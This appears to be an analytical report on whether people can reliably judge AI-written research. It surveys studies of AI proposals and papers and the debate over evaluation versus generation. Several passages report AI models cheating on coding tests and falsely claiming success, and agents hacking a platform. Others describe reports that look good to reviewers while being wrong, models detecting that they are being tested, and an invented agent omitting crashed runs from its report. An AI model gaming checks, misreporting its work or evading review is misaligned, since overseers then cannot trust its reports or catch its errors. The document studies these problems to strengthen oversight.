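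Experts can agree often and still have low accuracy. Two experts who agree on 77% of pairs could have an average accuracy as high as 88.5%, if they are right whenever they agree, or as low as 11.5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how their mistakes are related. If each expert is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.77 gives a p of about 0.87, assuming they do better than chance.

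Experts in the same field rarely make independent mistakes. Many physicists, for example, once believed in the aether. All ten researchers in TASTE came from two AI safety organisations, and people in a small field read many of the same papers. TASTE's filters can't remove a shared error, because a researcher who holds a mistaken theory may be very confident and see a large difference between two proposals. Somebody would have to carry out the proposals to learn whether the preferred ones lead to better research.

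### Proposals that reviewers rate as highly as human ones

Experts with limited time often rate AI proposals about as highly as human ones. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues hand-picked two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in the real selection round for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues think this is partly because models can produce good proposals and partly because reviewers who spend at most half an hour on each proposal can only judge so much.

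Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a study led from the Kavli IPMU, a physics institute in Japan. They took eight research ideas from human experts. For each idea, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four senior researchers scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, the human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51.

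The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but the AI plans caught up on average because a few of the human plans were thin, including one that scored only 2.4. The reviewers also disagreed with one another often enough that Liu and colleagues call their average relatively noisy. Before scoring each plan, the reviewers guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and they correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Those guesses may have affected the scores. Their reasons for suspecting an AI included suspiciously round timelines, missing citations and methods that made no sense for the project.

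People supplied the idea behind every plan, so the study compares only the planning. Since nobody carried out the plans, the equal scores don't show that the plans would have worked equally well.

### Ratings before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had people carry out research proposals. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas about language models without knowing their source, and judged the AI ideas more novel than the human ones. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each received one of these ideas at random, 24 from an AI agent and 19 from human experts. They spent an average of 103 hours building the method, running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the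 ideas came from.

The reviewers used the same ten-point scales before and after:

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure but finished behind on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance if each idea is treated as one data point. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the other group's, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

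Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers had no results to look at, so they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One reviewer of an AI idea wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. The second group could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed problems that the first group had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy use of computing power and results that probably wouldn't carry over to other settings.

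Changes made while carrying out the projects explain little of the fall in scores. AI ideas sometimes called for large panels of native speakers or other human raters, which had impressed the first reviewers, but the people running the projects used cheaper automatic scoring instead. This happened with six ideas, and leaving them out doesn't change the conclusions.

The results suggest two weaknesses in how reviewers judge proposals. First, reviewers were poor at telling which individual ideas would turn out well. Ratings before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be less exciting afterwards. Second, reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group, while their average estimate of how well the human ideas would work was almost exactly right. One plausible reason is that researchers who describe a method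 in convincing detail have often tried something similar, so the detail suggests the method might work, but a language model can supply the same detail without having tried anything.

All the ideas in this study were new ways of prompting language models, and the AI-generated ones came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better, but they may also write more persuasive proposals, so the gap between rated and actual quality won't necessarily shrink. About a hundred hours of work is enough to expose that gap for a prompting method. Even finished experiments may not provide such a clear test of a safety proposal about the behavior of much more capable future models.

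### What peer review of AI-written papers can catch

A finished paper gives reviewers more to assess than a proposal, and a few papers written largely by AI have passed peer review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known cases. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi for its main proceedings, though people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, concludes that fully autonomous systems do not yet consistently reach the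 standard of major venues.

An acceptance is weak evidence about a paper because conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because the committees agree on many rejections. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and about half of those are the same, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, so they disagree on about 25.

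AI makes this inconsistency easier to exploit, even by accident. Kong and colleagues cite one system that wrote papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Readers who hear only about the accepted paper can't tell how many were rejected before it.

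Reviewers also normally judge the manuscript, and some flaws don't appear there. Kong and colleagues note that AI-generated code can run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. The paper may describe the intended algorithm correctly, so a referee would have to read the code to find the mismatch. Other flaws are visible only in the logs of what the system did. If an agent tries 50 versions of an experiment and writes up only the best one, the paper may look just like a report on a single planned experiment. Kong and colleagues conclude that more automation can hide failures without removing them.

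Reviewers often can't get those records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research, most of them built on language models, and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the logs of what the system did or the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly. The same share reported any method for checking that a result was new.

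### Graders who had already worked on the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted more informed reviewers than a conference can provide. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2026 but had not yet made them public, and gave each team's research question to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. A member of each original team then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

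Both reviewers confidently rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses similar to the human teams'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

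Kirgis and colleagues could see from the logs how the papers had become so weak. The agent working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. After five hours, it had mildly positive results from the first method and dropped the other two without testing them. A finished paper rarely includes a decision like that. Kirgis and colleagues also searched the logs and code for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and found none. The agents had abandoned their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

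This is the most favourable result for human judgement among these studies, because people who had spent months on a question could say exactly what was wrong with an AI system's answer. But the answers were bad enough that less expert reviewers might have rejected them too. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same experts would catch a subtle error in a strong paper, or one that an agent had tried to conceal. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, so they would have been rejected before review. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study covered only two questions, although repeating one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

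The research group Epoch AI has graded newer models by hand on work its staff regularly do. In the first round, in October, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a scoring guide based on what Epoch expects of human work.

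*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's combined index of automatically scored benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. The benchmark index gave little sign of these weaknesses, which are similar to those Kirgis and colleagues saw in older models. In both studies, the graders judged the kind of work that they or their colleagues already knew how to do.

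## Whether judging research is easier than producing it

Graders who know how to do a piece of work can say what is wrong with an AI system's attempt at it. Plans to automate safety research require people to do the harder task of recognising good work that they could not have produced themselves, or not nearly as fast. Most of these plans rely on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that judging whether work is good takes less effort or skill than doing it.

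### Leike's case for handing over generation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that judging research is easier than producing it. Under the approach he described, AI systems would generate most alignment research, and people would spend their time evaluating it and discard whatever they could not evaluate rigorously.

Some of Leike's evidence comes from everyday life. Football fans can see which team is playing better, although few of them could play at that level. Most people can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers would gain nothing from assessing their staff if an assessment took as much work as the job. Computer science has a formal version of the claim that checking is easier than producing. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe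 that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

For research, Leike cites the NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes at least 1,000 hours, by Leike's estimate, and four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet the committees made the same decision 77% of the time, and Leike puts their agreement on accepting the most highly rated papers at 94%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions. The reviewers did better than that with about a hundredth of the effort it took to write the papers, but they were judging whether a paper belonged at NeurIPS, and Leike doesn't claim that their agreement shows anything beyond that.

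The essay also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the pills without a laboratory, and many of the supplements on sale are poor. Work designed to mislead may be especially hard to judge. For instance, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Leike is also unsure how much easier evaluation is when reviewers can't test the work. If they suspect that a program is dangerous, they can't safely run it, and writing their own version might take less effort than finding a hidden flaw.

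Leike adds that if people cannot evaluate alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. A commenter on Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), expected the opposite problem, writing that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. A field can have both problems, but in safety research, accepting a bad proposal is usually worse than failing to accept a good one.

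### A strong claim and a weak claim

In the same discussion, Leike distinguished two versions of the claim. The strong version is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If so, ordinary training on human ratings should be enough to produce a useful automated researcher. Leike thought this version was probably false, though perhaps true for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

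The strong version allows reviewers to reject good proposals, because an AI system can always generate more. But it requires them to reject almost every bad one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are good. A reviewer who accepts half of the good proposals and one in a thousand of the bad ones accepts 50 good proposals and about 10 bad ones. For 99% of the accepted proposals to be good, the reviewer could accept only about one in 20,000 of the bad ones.

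The weak version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, because the assistance helps them find flaws they would miss alone. Leike was generally optimistic about this version. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Leike gives the example of a large codebase written by a language model. A person reading it will miss subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been.

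This makes it easier to show that code is bad than that it is good. A reviewer can confirm every bug on a list without learning whether the list is complete. To accept the code, the reviewer needs some reason to think the second model would have found and reported any serious bug.

### Selecting for what looks good

In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the whole approach because training an AI system to produce strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

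Another commenter expressed the problem in *bits of selection*. One bit of selection halves a set of possibilities, so ten bits reduce it to about a thousandth of its size. Take a small, made-up example:

- There are 2²⁰ possible proposals, or about a million.
- Of these, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, look good to the reviewer.
- Of the ones that look good, 2⁵, or 32, are correct.

The reviewer supplies ten bits of selection by rejecting everything that looks bad, which raises the chance that a randomly chosen proposal is correct from 1 in 32,768 to 1 in 32. Picking out the 32 correct proposals from the remaining 1,024 would take another five bits, which the reviewer can't supply because all 1,024 look equally good. If the developer keeps training the system to score higher with this reviewer, it will get better at whatever else the reviewer likes, such as confident prose, but its proposals will be no more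 likely to be correct.

The commenter's own example had 2²⁰⁰ proposals that look promising, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would have about a one in a million trillion trillion chance of being correct. These numbers are also invented, and fewer proposals would still look promising after a longer review. The commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might survive the brief checks used in training, 2²⁰⁰ a month's study by a leading researcher, and 2¹⁵⁰ five years of study. In the small example, a longer review that cut the 1,024 proposals to 128 without losing any correct ones would raise the chance of a correct choice to 1 in 4.

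Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human preferences, questioned whether counting proposals is the right approach. The relevant factor is which kind of proposal is easier for an AI system to produce, since the system doesn't pick at random from everything that would pass review. Christiano agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier when the review is short. But he thought doing good work would quickly become easier than fooling the reviewer when the review is long and equally well-informed critics are pointing out flaws, though this depends on the kind of work. In experimental science, for example, far more fake laboratory notebooks are possible than genuine ones, but a scientist who expects months of questions from other specialists may find it easier to run the experiment than to invent a notebook that would withstand them.

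Christiano also pointed out that the counting argument applies to human authors. If it were decisive, almost every persuasive proposal written by a person would be bad too. He thought this was partly true, but he also thought people could estimate the danger better by imagining delegating the work to sociopathic humans.

Wentworth replied that human authors have another way to select proposals. They can observe their own reasoning, so they can trust the process that led to a proposal as well as the proposal itself. Colleagues can get some of this benefit if the author explains the reasoning well, since a person finds it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system may reason so differently from people that it would find it easier to make up a human-looking argument than to actually reason that way.

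On this view, the missing bits have to come from the system that produces the proposals, perhaps from how developers train it, and a reviewer who relies on them is trusting that system. Another commenter noted that the problem arises when developers reward a model for high ratings. A model that only imitated existing human research would make human mistakes at roughly the human rate, and could still speed up the work. But imitation gives reviewers no reason to expect better judgement from the model than from the people it imitates.

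Christiano took Wentworth to be claiming that evaluation is no easier than generation until people are almost perfect at evaluating, and considered this obviously wrong. The exchange ended with Wentworth agreeing that this was the crux of their disagreement. Every improvement in human judgement makes delegation safer if Christiano is right, but moderate improvements accomplish little if Wentworth is, because a system trained to pass people's review will find the remaining flaws in their judgement.

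### Flaws that the buyer doesn't notice

Wentworth's later objections don't depend on optimisation. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, and that their ignorance would limit the results more than any shortcoming of the AI.

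In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. The model answers by predicting what text would typically follow such a question on the internet. Researchers examine its internal activity and correctly report that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. Wentworth expects that many people would spot this mistake, but that real ones would be subtler. Trial and error doesn't help, because people can't learn from a failure they don't notice. Wentworth proposes that people learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding lets them catch more mistakes.

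A later reviewer of the post objected that it largely ignores the main reason for optimism, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer wrote that marketplaces of ideas would not work at all if this were false, but still thought that delegation would have to proceed one step at a time, with safeguards against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), predicting that close research into almost any household object would reveal defects that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. For example, a desk and screen may be at slightly the wrong height, so the owner bends to see the screen without noticing and hours later has a sore neck without knowing why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such defects because buyers don't know to look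 for them. Wentworth expects AI-written alignment research to be bad in ways that similarly go unnoticed.

In a comment on the same post, Wentworth argued that the comparison with NP proves little, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The answers to most practical questions are harder to check. A reader of a medical paper on inflammation after skull surgery can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but can't tell from the paper alone whether its main result is correct. Similarly, if a hundred people each build one part of an expensive product and the product fails, any one of them may be unable to find out whether their own part was at fault.

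Several readers replied that judging something can be easier than producing it without being easy. A chair buyer may miss defects, but testing whether a chair is comfortable is still much less work than building one. One reader wrote that hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter to this argument only if designing a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the flaws. Wentworth answered that people can live with a mediocre chair, but if a powerful AI system has even one property that is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify, verifying all its other properties isn't enough to make delegation safe.

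The readers are right about the comparison, and Wentworth is right that safety research has to meet an absolute standard. But a property that nobody can verify is also a problem when humans design the system, so it is a better argument for delaying powerful systems until people understand them than for leaving the research to humans.

How often such properties occur depends on the kind of research. Christiano put alignment somewhere between mathematics, where good work is much easier to recognise than to produce, and fields that rest on complicated judgements. Wentworth thinks that good work is easy to recognise in mathematics and physics because people there have found precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment still lacks such definitions. Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods.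 A large amount of that research could then help automate conceptual research, where experiments and formal methods are not much use for checking the work.

Judging conceptual research may be only slightly easier than producing it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a reply to this line of objection, concedes this and cites as evidence how confused people were in 2021 about the disagreements between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. The two had published their arguments at length, but readers still struggled to judge them.

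### Errors in individual pieces of research

None of these failures requires an AI system to have bad intentions. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes Wentworth's scenario in which a company asks an early, powerful AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", poor work that looks fine at first glance. Bowkis and colleagues develop a similar scenario in more detail, in which people approve convincing research by automated researchers that contains serious errors nobody has found. They set aside cases where the automated researchers sabotage the work or find no solution, since people would know about the latter failure.

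They assume only that the automated researchers are not scheming, which is weaker than assuming they are honest, because a model that cheats on a test without pursuing a long-term hidden goal still counts as non-scheming. They cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models are now several months old. The figures show that models can behave badly when a task is too hard for them, but not that this is hard to detect. Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

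They worry about two kinds of error. *Output-level failures* are mistakes in individual pieces of research, and *aggregation-level failures* are mistakes in combining those pieces. They give several reasons why output-level failures might be harder to spot in AI research than in human research.

The first is the effect of training on human approval. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training eliminates nine-tenths of those 80 and none of the others, 28 mistakes remain, including the same 20 that reviewers would have missed before. The share they miss rises from 20% to 71%, even though the papers have improved. Reviewers who find few mistakes may then read less carefully. Training can also make hidden mistakes more common if they make a paper more impressive, for example by exaggerating a result. This can happen without any intent to deceive.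 Human researchers also learn what referees like, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research is optimised more strongly for approval.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An automated researcher might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, and the model being tested could detect from the name that it was in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Less obviously, a model may detect from small details of style that another model wrote the test. This problem, too, requires no deception, and it has no close equivalent among human colleagues, who tend to make mistakes their reviewers have also made. It should shrink as reviewers gain experience, at least for mistakes like the file name, which are easy to check for once somebody has thought of them, but a new model might make new mistakes.

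Third, aligning a superhuman system may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. They might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that a model has learned from more data than any person could read. Non-specialists already face this problem with human experts, but other experts can usually check the work. If no human can follow an argument, people would have to rely on other AI systems to check it. This reason is the most speculative, and it doesn't apply to systems whose research people can still follow.

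The amount of research also matters. More papers contain more mistakes in total, and reviewers with too much to read are under pressure to hurry. Human research can also overwhelm reviewers, as happens at conferences, but the number of human researchers limits how fast it grows.

### When models choose the measure of success

So far, people have mostly chosen the measures that automated researchers try to improve. For example, Burns and colleagues devised a measure called "performance gap recovered", and Anthropic's agents then found ways to raise it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that models will eventually propose their own measures and new research programmes, and that people will come to resemble a funding body, reading the results and deciding who gets more resources.

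A flaw in a measure does more damage than a flaw in a single paper, because it affects all later research that uses the measure. If an automated researcher proposed measuring honesty by how often a model admits to a mistake, methods that teach models to confess would score well, including methods that teach them to confess to mistakes they didn't make. A hundred papers might then report steady progress, each with correct code and accurate figures, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

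The shortcuts that Anthropic's agents found show that people design flawed measures too. The researchers could recognise them because they knew what the score was supposed to represent. If a model designs the measure and other models optimise it, people can catch shortcuts only if they understand the measure well enough to recognise when a good score is meaningless.

### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

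People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of papers even if every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers suggesting that a new model is not scheming. All ten share a theory called the persona selection model, in which a language model behaves like one of the many characters it learned to imitate in training.

Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose an assessor thinks, before reading the papers, that there is a 50% chance the new model is scheming. Each paper reports a result that would be twice as likely if the model were not scheming than if it were.

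If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is not scheming. Ten papers would raise those odds from even to 1,024 to 1, reducing the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that the results mean this only if the shared theory is correct. If the theory is wrong, schemers and non-schemers would do equally well in all ten experiments, and the papers would provide no evidence either way. After reading them, the assessor still thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. The probability of scheming is then:

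(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 50%) ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times higher than the first estimate, although all ten papers reported their results accurately.

| Illustrative case | Probability that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Before reading any papers | 50% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers that share a theory with a 20% chance of being wrong | 10% |
| The same ten papers, after a test of the theory cuts that chance to 2% | 1.1% |

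Writing more papers of the same kind would hardly help. Even if the model were certain to be safe when the theory is right, the 20% chance that the theory is wrong would still add ten percentage points to the risk that the model is unsafe. One study that tested the theory could help more than another ninety papers that assumed it. But researchers have to notice the assumption before they can test it, and the example is dangerous because nobody has noticed it.

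Assumptions can connect papers in ways that are hard to see. If you toss two coins and record whether they match, you can't predict any one of the three results from just one of the others, but any two determine the third. A group of papers can be linked in the same way, and an assessor who compared them two at a time would find no connection. The links can also change. Many papers might have ruled out the possibility that a model could influence its own training, and if a new model learned to do so, all of those papers would become unreliable at once.

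Human researchers also make correlated errors, as the aether showed, and human reviewers share biases with the people whose work they review. Copies of one AI model have even more in common, because they share the same weights, training data and training process. Ten copies may therefore all overlook something that one of ten human teams might have caught. Using models from several developers might reduce this risk, although models that learned from similar data could still share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends heavily on how much more correlated errors are in AI research, but they don't measure this.

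All of this applies even if the automated researcher is honest. It might list its assumptions, which would help, but it can't list any it hasn't identified.

An assessor could simplify the task by having an AI system select the few most important papers. People could then study those papers and their connections carefully, but they would be trusting the system's judgement of what was important. Bowkis and colleagues also consider having models condense a large body of research into a few new studies. They see some promise in methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where specialists already map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They doubt that breaking the assessment into smaller questions would be enough, because somebody would still have to recombine the correlated answers.

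Bowkis and colleagues point out that later results correct shared mistakes better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In safety research, the correction may come too late, and by then a wrongly approved model might be helping to assess its successor.

### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge some kinds of research, developers could train models on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that has to design experiments that test whether another model is honest. Since people may not be able to tell which designs are good, the developer could instead train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. These predictions are easy to check, and making them well might require understanding why models behave as they do.

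Some people expect broad training on checkable tasks to improve performance on fuzzy ones too, and writing is a fuzzy task that language models already do well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so developers can train for it directly. In the honesty example, a model trained to predict the results of existing tests learns what those tests measure. If the tests measure honesty poorly, the model may become very good at predicting their results and still design poor experiments. People couldn't judge the designs to begin with, so they couldn't check whether the skill had carried over.

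Leike raised a similar concern in a 2022 essay, writing that developers who rely mainly on such transfer, instead of evaluating what their systems do, are "flying blind". He proposed that they keep evaluating, with AI assistance, however hard the tasks become. Bowkis and colleagues think either approach might work but both have unsolved problems.

They suggest studying the question with tasks that have known answers. Non-specialists could judge work with AI help, and specialists in the field could then check their verdicts. Models could attempt research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. Or one team could have a model hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find with AI help. This last study would show which errors get past which kinds of review, but its errors would be deliberate, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes that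 the model itself fails to detect.

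## When the model has read more than the reviewer can

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. Over a week, the agent reads papers, writes code, runs 60 experiments and takes notes. It concludes in a ten-page report that the method cuts deceptive answers from 12% to 4%. An expert on deception in language models reviews the report and finds nothing wrong.

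The conclusion depends on the agent's whole working context, of which the ten pages are a small part. In this invented case, nine of the experiments crashed, and the agent left them out as technical failures. They crashed because the trained model gave extremely long answers to the same questions on which it still lied. One line in the logs records why the runs crashed, and another, from days later, records the decision to leave them out, but the report mentions neither.

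The reviewer can test the report by reading the working context or by asking the agent about it. The reviewer doesn't have time to read it, so they ask whether the agent left out any results that would change the conclusion, and the agent says no. The agent is being honest, because it took the crashes for a technical problem, but its answer depends on the same judgement the reviewer wanted to test. A dishonest agent would also have said no, so a reviewer who accepts the report because of this answer is trusting the agent.

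Questions help more when the answers lead to something the reviewer can inspect. A reviewer who asks for a list of every excluded run and its place in the logs can check each one, though confirming that nine listed runs crashed doesn't show that the list is complete. Software developers face the same choice when an AI tool comments on their code. One developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they either go to the line a comment refers to and "come to my own conclusion" or ask the tool follow-up questions. Only going to the line checks the tool.

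The way developers train models may also lead reviewers to ask fewer questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. A model that learns from those preferences will tend to write reports that sound complete.

### Expertise, volume and missing context

A review can fail because the reviewer knows too little, has too much to read, or hasn't seen the material the conclusion depends on. Discussions of human oversight often conflate these problems. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. The list separates limited attention and throughput from limited expertise, but it does not include missing context.

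The gaps differ in what would close them. A reviewer who saw both log lines but didn't understand why the crashes mattered would need more training or a better-qualified colleague. A reviewer who could judge any one of a thousand papers but has time for only fifty needs more hours or more reviewers. The deception expert needs none of these to judge a ten-page report, and would have spotted the problem within a minute if shown the two log lines together.

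If the expert gets all the logs, the missing context is there but there is too much to read, and adding reviewers only partly solves this. Suppose ten people divide the logs at random so that every line gets read. The chance that the same person reads both of the important lines is one in ten. Otherwise, one reviewer sees crashes with an odd cause and another sees a routine decision to drop failed runs. They could work out the connection together, but neither has a reason to mention what they saw.

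Human research groups have the same difficulty, and they usually manage it by following the work as it happens. A supervisor who has talked to a student every week remembers the crashes. People still pick up some of this context when they work with agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. As agents need less help, their supervisors will learn less about how the work was done.

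Ding and colleagues found that most research systems come without their logs, so outside reviewers often can't get the context. Kirgis and colleagues had the logs, and needed them to see how their agents' papers had become so weak.

### How much an agent reads

A *context window* is all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Developers measure it in *tokens*, the pieces of words a model processes. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for most of its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 for that model. Instructions, documents, the results of every tool the model uses and the model's reasoning all count towards the limit.

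A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that word count for its older models but about 555,000 words since Claude Opus 4.7, which splits text into smaller pieces. Reading 555,000 words at the same speed would take 37 hours. Brysbaert (2019) reviewed 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most read between 175 and 300, so 750,000 words would take them between 42 and 71 hours. The studies measured ordinary prose, and somebody who has to understand code or experimental logs will read more slowly. But much of an agent's context is repetitive output that nobody needs to read word by word.

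Speed-reading won't let a reviewer keep up with the model. Brysbaert cites an earlier review that found people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, a reviewer would need twelve and a half hours to read the whole context.

An agent can also use more material in a task than fits in one window. When the window fills up, the software can replace earlier material with a summary, which is called *compaction*, and the agent carries on. Agents also keep plans, code, results and notes in files outside the window, as OpenAI recommends in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a guide to its coding agent. A week of work may therefore fill many windows, and a reviewer would need 50 hours to read just one.

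Compaction also affects what a reviewer can learn by asking the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement acknowledges that each round can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent that hit the crashes on its second day may, by the seventh, have only the note "nine runs failed for technical reasons", which it could repeat in good faith. OpenAI's newer approach lets Astra keep notes across windows and search the earlier ones, so the agent could still find the original log line if it searched for it.

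Models have become much better at finding things in long texts. On a test in which a model must retrieve one of eight similar items from a text of 500,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports a score of 96.3% for Astra and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People's reading speed hasn't improved comparably. But Anthropic warns that models' accuracy and recall get worse as a context grows, which developers call *context rot*. Finding a passage on request is also easier than noticing that two passages together undermine a conclusion, so a high score on the retrieval test doesn't mean that a model would have caught the mistake about the crashes.

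The pressure is greatest when something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI platform Hugging Face, three outside investigators had a total of six days at the company to form their own view of the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What a reviewer can find in five hours

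A reviewer with five hours can read a tenth of a context that takes 50 hours to read. If the context contains one decisive error, obvious to anyone who reads the passage it is in, a reviewer who picks passages at random has a one in ten chance of finding it.

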